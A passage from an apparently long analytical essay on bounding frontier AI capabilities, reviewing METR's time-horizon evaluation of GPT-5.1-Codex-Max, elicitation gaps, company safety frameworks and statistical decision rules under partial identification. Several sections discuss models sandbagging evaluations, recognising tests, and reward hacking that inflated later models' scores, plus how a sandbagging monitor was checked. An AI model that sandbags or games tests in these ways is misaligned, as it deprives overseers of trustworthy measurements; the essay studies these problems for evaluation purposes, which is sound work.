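The effect is so large because METR's fitted curve is shallow. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded half the time on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes and still only 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes. When the success rate changes this slowly with task length, a small rise in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way. With the slope implied by these two figures, a rise from 50% to 57% on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes is enough to move the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes. Fourteen runs could produce that rise if most of them were on longer tasks, because the suite had few of those.

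The calculation also gives some runs more weight than others. METR (2026) explains in a March note on its modelling assumptions that each task counts for less if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. A few runs in small families can therefore have a disproportionate influence on the result.

The note also gives a real example of how extra successes on short tasks can lower the estimate by making the curve steeper. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

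Most of the other analysis choices METR tried also lower the horizons of recent models. Different curve shapes reduce them by up to 35%, and correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure reduced them by up to 20%. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, but the confidence interval already includes it. These findings are mildly reassuring for a below-threshold verdict, because overestimating a model's horizon is safer than underestimating it.

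### Whether better elicitation would have helped

The checks on scaffolds and token budgets are evidence about k. OpenAI designed the Codex scaffold for its own models, yet it did much worse than METR's scaffold. A simple scaffold that condenses the agent's history when it gets too long also seemed to do worse than METR's, but by less. METR could not run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is rough.

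In a fuller comparison in February, METR (2026) resampled its data many times to see how often each scaffold did better. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of the samples. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7%, which is nearly a tie. People mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help even though no user was present.

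These results make it unlikely that METR missed a large gain from a popular ready-made scaffold. They put no upper bound on the gain from a scaffold built for the tasks, and the Codex result shows how much the choice of scaffold can matter. An evaluator who had used only Codex would have reported a horizon of less than an hour, and k would have been at least 2.7.

METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget yet. In the February comparison, it gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and the horizon barely changed. This is good evidence that more tokens would have added little to one long run with those scaffolds. The models AISI tested kept improving on hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of work or other ways of dividing the budget.

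METR had little time for elicitation. It got access to an early version of the model on 4 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a draft of the report two days later. The whole evaluation took two weeks, whereas 20 business days is appropriate for most risks under the EU code of practice.

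METR also checked that a shortage of solvable hard tasks had not held the score down. It calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched, on each task, the best result any real agent had achieved on it. This came to about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The suite could therefore register scores far above 2 hours 42 minutes, but it might not have been able to register a model at METR's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes.

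Two tasks outside the main suite were long enough to bear directly on the 20-hour limit: writing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and building a text adventure game. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all ten attempts. For a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, the fitted curve predicts about 16% success on 20-hour tasks, so ten independent attempts would all fail about one time in six. For a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes and the same slope, it predicts about 42%, and ten independent failures would be very unlikely. But five attempts at the same task are far from independent, so ten failures on two tasks are modest evidence.

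### What METR took on OpenAI's word

METR sent OpenAI a list of questions and published a summary of the answers. It assumed the answers were true for the assessment and did not verify them. Several of them support the premise that k is small.

OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. This matters because the concern is that OpenAI's own engineers, who know the model better than any outside evaluator, could use it to speed up their research. The assurance covers only known techniques and gives no figure for "drastically". An internal tool that raised the horizon by 60% might not count as drastic, yet it would take the worst case past 20 hours. If OpenAI had stated that no internal tool raised the horizon by more than 25%, METR could have set k at 1.25, and the worst case would have been about 16 hours 45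 minutes. Readers could then have checked the arithmetic, although the limit would still have depended on OpenAI's honesty and on nobody finding a better method.

OpenAI also gave assurances about sandbagging, saying that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR looked for its own evidence in 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. The monitor flagged seven for possible sandbagging, but human reviewers judged them all to be false alarms.

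Only 31 of those transcripts came from a capability test, RE-Bench. In earlier trials, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it worked as well here and the runs were independent, finding none in 31 would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 12% on the share of runs with sandbagging. This bound also assumes that a sandbagging model reveals its plan in its written reasoning. METR expected the model to recognise its tests fairly easily and called its own evidence on sandbagging weak.

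METR gave more weight to the fact that its result agreed with other benchmarks and with what OpenAI expected from the computing power used in training. Sandbagging could explain this agreement only if the model had held back by similar amounts on several tests, or if earlier models had held back too.

The 20-hour limit also depends partly on confidential information from OpenAI, which outsiders cannot assess. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, though METR reports that their review changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI also benefited from a favourable verdict, which is a reason to want independent confirmation of its assurances. Because METR published those assurances, readers can at least see which premise would fail if one of them proved false.

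### Extending the trend by six months

A company can use a model to speed up its research before releasing the model publicly, so testing each model just before release may be too late. METR therefore tried to put an upper bound on how capable OpenAI's next models might be. It resampled its data, and for each sample it estimated the growth rate of the time horizons of OpenAI's models and the current horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It then projected that growth forward from 60 days in the past, in case OpenAI had already been using similar models internally. The 97.5th percentile of these projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes.

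This percentile allows for uncertainty about the growth rate and the starting point, but only on the assumption that growth continues in the same way. It does not include the chance of an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. METR states that it cannot rule these out and makes the verdict conditional on neither happening. METR had several years of data on past growth, but had been making forecasts for only about eight months.

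METR's earlier report on GPT-5 depended on a more circular premise. It found that "incremental" development posed little risk, and defined incremental development as an improvement no greater than that from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. This came close to assuming that future models would not be much more capable in order to conclude that they would not be dangerous. METR recognised the problem and based the new forecast on a period of time instead. But the new forecast still assumes that nothing breaks the trend, which excludes many of the ways it could be too low.

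METR chose 20 hours because it believed most reasonable projections would be lower. If the corrections from the earlier checks raise every horizon by the same proportion and leave the growth rate unchanged, removing the faulty tasks gives a worst case of about 17 hours, and counting reward hacks as successes gives about 19. Doing both gives about 26 hours, which exceeds the limit. METR had good reasons not to count cheating as success, so 26 hours is unlikely. But the 20-hour limit depends on that scoring decision, even if the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looks safe either way.

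### From a 20-hour horizon to real danger

The fourth premise is that benchmark results give a rough upper bound on practical ability. METR bases this on its observation that AI agents usually do worse in messy practical settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could complete hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's study from early 2025, experienced open-source developers gained little or no productivity from AI, even though models already had time horizons of about an hour.

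A benchmark can also understate practical ability, for example if people use the model with tools and colleagues that the test leaves out. The productivity study measured early-2025 models used by people who were still learning how to work with them, and a company that reorganised its research around AI agents might gain much more.

For the tenfold speed-up, METR has a more specific argument. A developer who has an AI write code still needs to review, correct and understand it, which METR believes takes more than 10% of the time that writing it would have taken, at least in some areas. If review takes a share r of the original time and everything else takes no time at all, the speed-up is

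1 / r.

With r = 10%, the speedup is at most tenfold, and with r = 15% it is at most 6.7-fold. Review is a necessary step that can limit the speed of the whole task. The limit disappears if developers stop checking the code in detail, or if a second AI model checks it reliably. METR argues that on-trend models would be too unreliable for that. It expected the horizon for 80% success to be about a quarter of the horizon for 50% success, so a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would fail one time in five on tasks of about 5 hours.

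For rogue replication, METR expected a model to need far greater reliability, because it would have to keep its resources while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. This seems plausible, but the 20-hour limit is METR's judgement about how much skill these activities require, not a figure derived from a measured relationship between time horizons and success at replication.

### What METR measured afterwards

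Later results allow a partial check of the projection, though METR has since changed its test. In January, METR (2026) announced a larger suite, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. The new suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%. A horizon measured on the new suite is therefore not directly comparable with the 13 hours 25 minutes.

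METR added GPT-5.4 to its public results on 10 April 2026, within the period the projection covered. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives its horizon as about 5.7 hours, or about 13 hours with reward hacks counted as successes. The article is AI-generated and relays the figures second-hand, so they deserve some caution. Adjusted for the new suite and the corrected fitting procedure, 5.7 hours corresponds to between 3.7 and 6.4 hours on the old scale. That is less than half of METR's worst case, and close to what one would expect if the November estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes had doubled every four to seven months, the range of rates METR had seen before.

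If reward hacks count as successes, the 13 hours should be compared with a worst case calculated the same way, which is about 19 hours on the old scale. The projection passes that comparison too, but by a smaller margin.

This supports the premise about the trend for the OpenAI models that METR measured, but gives much less support to the premise about elicitation. METR measured GPT-5.4 with broadly the same methods as the earlier models, so if those methods had missed half of what each model could do, the results would still have followed the projection. The comparison also leaves out any stronger models that OpenAI had not released. METR cautions against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and its results page listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate.

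The projection was only for OpenAI. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes on the new suite, and at 7 hours 11 minutes with only the private tasks. The projection would have left much less margin as a limit for the whole industry than GPT-5.4's result suggests.

Cheating has since become a much larger problem for this kind of bound. Counting reward hacks as successes barely mattered in November 2025, when it multiplied the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 1.4. The factor was about 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and more than 20 in METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the main measurement unusable. METR also could not use its suite to confirm that a model close to the 20-hour limit was below that limit, because the suite is unreliable above 16 hours.

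### Safety margins in company policies and the EU code

The gap between the projected worst case and the 20-hour limit is a safety margin of about 49%. Companies need a similar margin when they decide whether a model has reached one of their own thresholds. The December 2025 assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It states that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

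To set a margin for elicitation, a developer needs to have a clear threshold and to consider what outsiders can do with a model as methods improve. The three leading companies had low or uneven scores on both.

| Company | Descriptive capability thresholds | Tracking outside changes, such as cheaper elicitation | Risk analysis overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 10% or less | 21% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% or less | 28% |
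| Google DeepMind | 25% | 50% | 21% |

Anthropic and OpenAI scored better on thresholds because they define several levels of capability, each with its own response, while Google DeepMind mostly uses a single critical level. Google DeepMind scored better on outside changes because its policy considers information beyond the model, including the company's progress in accelerating machine-learning research. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

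The EU code of practice is more explicit about margins. Companies that sign it must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment. Each company sets the size of its own margin. The code's other elicitation requirements concern effort, such as matching the resources of misuse actors, so a company could meet them and still not know whether its elicitation gap was 5 points or 40.

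Neither the three companies' frameworks nor the EU code appears to state a numerical cap on the elicitation gap or a reason for choosing one, although companies may have added one in revisions since December 2025. Most frameworks would have little use for a cap as written, because a developer can't tell whether 20% plus a 25-point cap is below a threshold such as "meaningful uplift" if the phrase is undefined. The assessment found that many thresholds used such phrases without defining them, and that eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds.

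OpenAI's policy is a partial exception. A model reaches one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement if it produces a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. To use an elicitation cap with this threshold, OpenAI would need to know how a higher test score translates into faster research. METR's argument about reviewing code would not be enough, because if review takes 10% of the original time, that rules out a speed-up of more than tenfold but not the fivefold one in OpenAI's threshold.

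## From an estimated bound to a verdict

The upper bounds in the running example don't include sampling error, although the evaluator measured the pass rates on only 200 tasks. Another 200 tasks of the same kind would give slightly different pass rates and possibly a very different bound, because extrapolation magnifies small differences. A developer has to allow for this error before giving a below-threshold verdict. If the resulting range includes the threshold, the developer has to choose safeguards without knowing which side of the threshold the model is on.

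### Confidence limits for a range

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. When the data identify only a range, an analyst can design the interval to capture either the whole range or just the true value inside it. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed the second kind, which is shorter. If the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one end, so the interval will almost never miss it on the far side. The analyst can therefore allow the full 5% risk of error on the near side, which means extending each end by 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, notes that a 90% interval for the range is then a 95% interval for the true value.

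This difference affects the verdict in the running example. If each doubling of the token budget adds no more than the last one did, and there is no search shortfall, true capability is between 20% and 36.6%. The standard errors of these bounds are about 2.8 and 6.9 percentage points. The 50% threshold falls inside a 95% interval for the whole range (14.5% to 50.1%) but outside a 95% interval for true capability (15.3% to 47.9%).

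The shorter interval is unreliable when the range is very narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends and the interval can miss it on either side. Imbens and Manski therefore replace 1.64 with a number C that solves

Φ(C + width / standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. C is 1.96 when the width is zero and falls towards 1.64 as the range widens. In the running example, the range is about 2.4 standard errors wide, and C is already almost exactly 1.64. Stoye found that this correction depends on a condition that Imbens and Manski had overlooked. When the true width is close to zero, the analyst must be able to estimate it unusually precisely. This is possible when the range comes from missing answers, as in the staff survey, but not in many other problems.

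A below-threshold verdict is simpler because the developer needs only an upper limit. If the developer adds 1.64 standard errors to the estimated upper bound, the result is above the true upper bound, and so above every value in the identified set, in about 95% of samples, however narrow the set is. This also addresses a concern that Molinari attributes to Henry and Onatski, that policymakers who want robust decisions may prefer an interval that covers the whole set.

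### How many tasks the verdict needs

The upper bound of 36.6% gives some tasks much more weight than others. A task that the model solved within 5 million tokens counts once. A task that it first solved between 5 and 10 million counts once in the pass rate and another 3.32 times in the extrapolation, because the criminal group's budget is 3.32 doublings above the evaluator's. The bound is therefore

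upper bound = 15% + 4.32 × 5% = 36.6%.

To find the standard error, give each task a value of 1, 4.32 or 0, depending on whether the model solved it by 5 million tokens, solved it between 5 and 10 million, or failed it. Then

average value = 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.366,

average squared value = 0.15 × 1² + 0.05 × 4.32² = 1.084,

variance = 1.084 − 0.366² = 0.950,

standard error = √(0.950 / 200) = 0.069.

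The one-sided 95% limit is 36.6% plus 1.645 × 6.9 points, or about 47.9%. This is below the threshold, but only by about 2 points, which is all the room there is for any search shortfall. If a better scaffold would have solved five more of the 200 tasks at the group's budget, the developer could no longer give the verdict. With 100 tasks and the same pass rates, the standard error would be 9.7 points and the limit 52.6%, which is above the threshold even without a shortfall.

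The table gives the limit under several assumptions, and the number of tasks that would bring it below 50% if the pass rates stayed the same.

| Assumption | Upper bound | 95% limit with 200 tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns per doubling, no search shortfall | 36.6% | 47.9% | 144 |
| The same, with a shortfall of up to 5 points | 41.6% | 52.9% | about 370 |
| The same, with a shortfall of up to 10 points | 46.6% | 57.9% | about 2,240 |
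| Diminishing returns on the log-odds scale, no shortfall | 44.3% | about 61% | about 1,770 |

A developer that makes weaker assumptions therefore gets a wider range and needs a larger test. If the shortfall could be more than 13.4 points, no number of tasks would be enough, because the upper bound would be above the threshold.

The evaluator has already reduced the sampling error without adding tasks by using the same tasks at every budget. If it had measured the pass rates at 5 and 10 million tokens on two separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error would have been about 14.8 points and the limit about 61%.

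The evaluator could also measure the slope over both observed doublings instead of only the last one. If returns diminish, the average gain over the two doublings is at least as large as the gain in the second, so it also gives a valid upper bound. In the running example, both methods give an estimated bound of 36.6%, but the longer stretch contains 20 newly solved tasks instead of 10, so the standard error falls to 5.8 points and the limit to 46.2%. The developer has to choose the method before seeing the results, because picking the lower of the two limits afterwards would make it too low on average.

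### When the usual error bars are too narrow

The limit of 47.9% depends on a normal approximation, which works best when many tasks contribute to the result. Here, most of the uncertainty comes from the 10 tasks that the model solved between 5 and 10 million tokens, each of which adds about 2 points to the bound. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such approximations on simulated tests of various sizes. With 100 tasks, 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. They did so less often with fewer tasks, and the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero for a model that passes or fails every task.

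For a single pass rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well with small samples, or a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible pass rate as equally likely. If we extend the Bayesian method to the three groups of tasks in the running example, treating every possible division among them as equally likely, the 95% limit is about 51%, just above the threshold. Part of the increase comes from the starting assumption, which acts like adding one task to each group. But a verdict that depends on which of two reasonable statistical methods is used is too close to rely on, so the developer should treat 200 tasks as barely enough.

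Both calculations also assume the tasks are independent. Suppose the evaluator built the 200 tasks on 40 simulated networks, with five tasks on each. A model that understands one network may solve several of its tasks. If the values of tasks on the same network have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the limit from the normal approximation rises to 51.8%. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for such groups also gave unreliable intervals with little data.

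### Withholding the verdict

Suppose the developer is less confident about diminishing returns and allows each further doubling to add as many as 12 points. True capability is then between 20% and about 60%, and allowing for sampling error would widen this range. The data and assumptions don't support a verdict that capability is above the threshold or below it.

The most accurate report is that the test was inconclusive. The developer still has to decide how to handle the model in the meantime, so withholding a verdict is cautious only if the stronger safeguards stay in place until there is one. If the policy were to add them only after a model has been shown to exceed the threshold, an inconclusive test would lead to a release without them.

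Withholding the verdict also gives the evaluator time to collect more useful data. Judging by AISI's costs, rerunning all 200 tasks at the criminal group's budget might cost around $4,000. If the model solved 35% of them, the standard error would be 3.4 points and the one-sided 95% upper limit would be 40.5%. That would leave 9.5 points for the search shortfall instead of 2, and the evaluator would not need to assume anything about the shape of the curve.

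### Comparing the worst mistakes

If the developer has to decide now, it can compare the losses from each mistake. Suppose releasing the model without stronger safeguards causes a loss of *a* for every point by which its true capability exceeds 50%, and applying them causes a loss of *b* for every point by which it falls short of 50%. Suppose also that the right choice causes no loss.

Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in hindsight. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With a range of 20% to 60%,

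largest regret from declaring the model below the threshold = (60 − 50) × a = 10a,

largest regret from applying stronger safeguards = (50 − 20) × b = 30b.

The rule therefore favours declaring the model below the threshold only if 10a is less than 30b, meaning that a missed danger does less than three times as much harm per point as needless caution. For a model that might help criminals break into hospitals, the ratio is probably much higher, so the rule would favour the safeguards.

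This rule can favour treating a model as safe when there is little evidence that it is. With no assumptions about elicitation, the range is 20% to 100%, and the rule still favours release without stronger safeguards if a is less than 0.6 times b. A worse test can make the rule favour release in more cases. If a broken scaffold had lowered the measured pass rate to 5%, the range would be 5% to 100%, and the limit on a would rise to 0.9 times b, even though the test would have provided less information about the model. A developer that uses minimax regret should therefore describe the result as a decision based on costs, not as a below-threshold verdict.

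The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst-case outcome. Manski notes that it generally agrees with minimax regret only in special cases, such as when the best achievable outcome is the same whatever the truth. The example above is one of these cases, because the right choice always costs nothing. But suppose stronger safeguards cost 10 million euros whatever the model can do, and prevent all harm. Without them, the harm would be 15 million if true capability is 60%, and nothing if it is below 50%. Under maximin, the developer would choose the safeguards, because a certain loss of 10 million is better than a possible loss of 15 million. Under minimax regret, it would go without them, because its regret would then be at most 5 million, compared with 10 million if it paid for safeguards that turned out to be unnecessary.

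*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) prefers minimax regret when it is hard to assign probabilities, citing the criticism that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that under fairly general conditions maximin keeps the status quo regardless of the data. The same can happen here if the developer chooses its rule before the test. A very capable model could do badly by chance, so any rule that sometimes omits the safeguards risks a very large loss. If that loss is more than 10 million, maximin applies the safeguards whatever the test result. This may be acceptable for a catastrophic risk, but the developer would have no reason to pay for the test.

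### Decision rules that also allow for sampling error

Statisticians often begin by discarding dominated rules. A rule is dominated if another rule does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in at least one case. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that under partial identification, this step can fail to eliminate any rules. The same test results are compatible with true capability above and below the threshold, so any change to a rule that helps in one case hurts in the other. Even a perverse rule that declared models safe only when they scored highly would survive. Their proof covers normally distributed data and some other common types.

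Minimax regret does not always give a unique answer either. For a broad class of problems, Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that if the range is wide enough compared with the sampling error, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret. Two of these rules can lead to different actions from the same data, and all of them sometimes require a random choice.

A developer would find it hard to defend a coin toss to a regulator, but it could apply stronger safeguards to only some customers. Manski studies a planner who can give different treatments to different parts of a population. If the loss per point is three times as large for a missed danger as for needless caution, the minimax-regret solution is to give half of the customers the model without stronger safeguards. The largest regret is then 15b, compared with 30b if all customers are treated the same. The planner can also learn from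 the results and adjust the shares later, which Manski calls adaptive diversification.

This works better for medicines than for dangerous AI models. The calculation assumes that halving the number of customers halves the harm, but one criminal group could cause most of it. If that group gets the less protected version, the safeguards on the other version do little good. A limited release to customers whose identity the developer has checked might reduce the risk more, because the developer would not be choosing them at random.

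### Putting probabilities on the gap

A Bayesian developer assigns probabilities, called a prior, to the possible sizes of the elicitation gap and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. With a measured pass rate of 20% and a gap of at most 40 points, a developer might consider every gap in that range equally likely. The probability that true capability exceeds 50% is then 25%. The expected loss is 1.25a from releasing the model without stronger safeguards and 11.25b from applying them, so the developer would release it without them if a is less than nine times b. Under minimax regret, the developer would do so only if a is less than three times b, because that rule depends on the worst case regardless of how likely it is.

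Another developer with the same test results might think that each further 10 points of gap is a third as likely as the previous 10. The probabilities of a gap of 0 to 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 30 and 30 to 40 points are then 67.5%, 22.5%, 7.5% and 2.5%. This developer is 97.5% sure that the model is below the threshold.

In most statistical problems, such disagreements shrink as data accumulate, but here they may not, because every gap within the range predicts the same test results. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* shows that as the sample grows, the probability of values outside the identified set falls rapidly towards zero, but values inside it always keep some probability. If the evaluator ran 20,000 tasks instead of 200 and again measured 20%, the first developer would still put the chance of exceeding the threshold at 25%, and the second at 2.5%.

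Bayesian intervals can therefore look more precise than the data allow. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) found in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that, in large samples, standard Bayesian intervals leave out part of the estimated identified set, while ordinary confidence intervals extend beyond it. The second developer's one-sided 95% limit would be below 50% even though the identified set extends to 60%. A reader who saw only that limit might think the test ruled out a dangerous capability, when it was the prior that did.

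A prior can still be useful if evidence supports it. Suppose a developer has compared the original scores of 30 earlier models with the best results anyone later achieved, and found only one gap above 30 points. If the earlier models are a good guide to the next one, this is a reason to consider a large gap unlikely. Because this information comes from other models, the developer should report the prior separately and let readers replace it with their own.

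Some Bayesian methods avoid choosing a prior for the gap. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) uses a prior only for quantities we can learn from data, such as pass rates, and reports a range for the identified set. Molinari describes a related method by Kitagawa and Giacomini, which combines a single prior for those quantities with every possible prior for the rest. In the two developers' disagreement, this method would allow any probability from 0 to 100% that the model exceeds the threshold.

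### What a range leaves out

A range can also leave out useful information. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, calls Manski's approach principled and coherent but objects that researchers who use it have often reported only the bounds. Two data sets can give the same bounds even if one contains clear evidence of an effect in part of the population and the other contains none.

Imbens's example is a study in which randomly chosen doctors received a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients against flu. The bounds on the vaccine's average effect ran from a 24-point reduction in the probability of hospitalisation to a 64-point increase, a range almost useless to a doctor. For the roughly 12% of patients who would be vaccinated only if their doctor received the letter, the estimated effect was a reduction of 12.5 points, with a standard error of 9. That estimate is uncertain and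 covers a small group, but it provides information that the bounds do not. Imbens recommends reporting both.

Suppose two models each solve 20% of the tasks in a capability test. The first model's score stopped rising at 2.5 million tokens, and four different scaffolds all produced about the same score. The second model's score rose 10 points the last time the token budget was doubled, and every new scaffold raised it. Without assumptions about elicitation, the range for true capability is 20% to 100% for both models, but most evaluators would worry more about the second. A report that gives the capability curve and the result for each scaffold alongside the range lets readers see the difference.

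Manski objects to unsupported precision, including precision gained by answering an easier question. He quotes the statistician John Tukey, who preferred an approximate answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one. Imbens and Manski disagree about how much attention the easier question deserves, but a developer can follow both by publishing the pass rate and the range, and stating that only the range describes what the criminal group could achieve.

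Manski also warns that a stronger assumption reduces the largest regret only if it is true. Suppose a missed danger is ten times as harmful per point as needless caution. With a range of 20% to 60%, the largest regret from declaring the model below the threshold is 100b, and the developer should apply the safeguards. If the developer assumes diminishing returns per doubling, the upper bound falls to 36.6% and the calculated regret from that declaration falls to zero. But if true capability is 60%, a developer who declares the model below the threshold still loses 100b.
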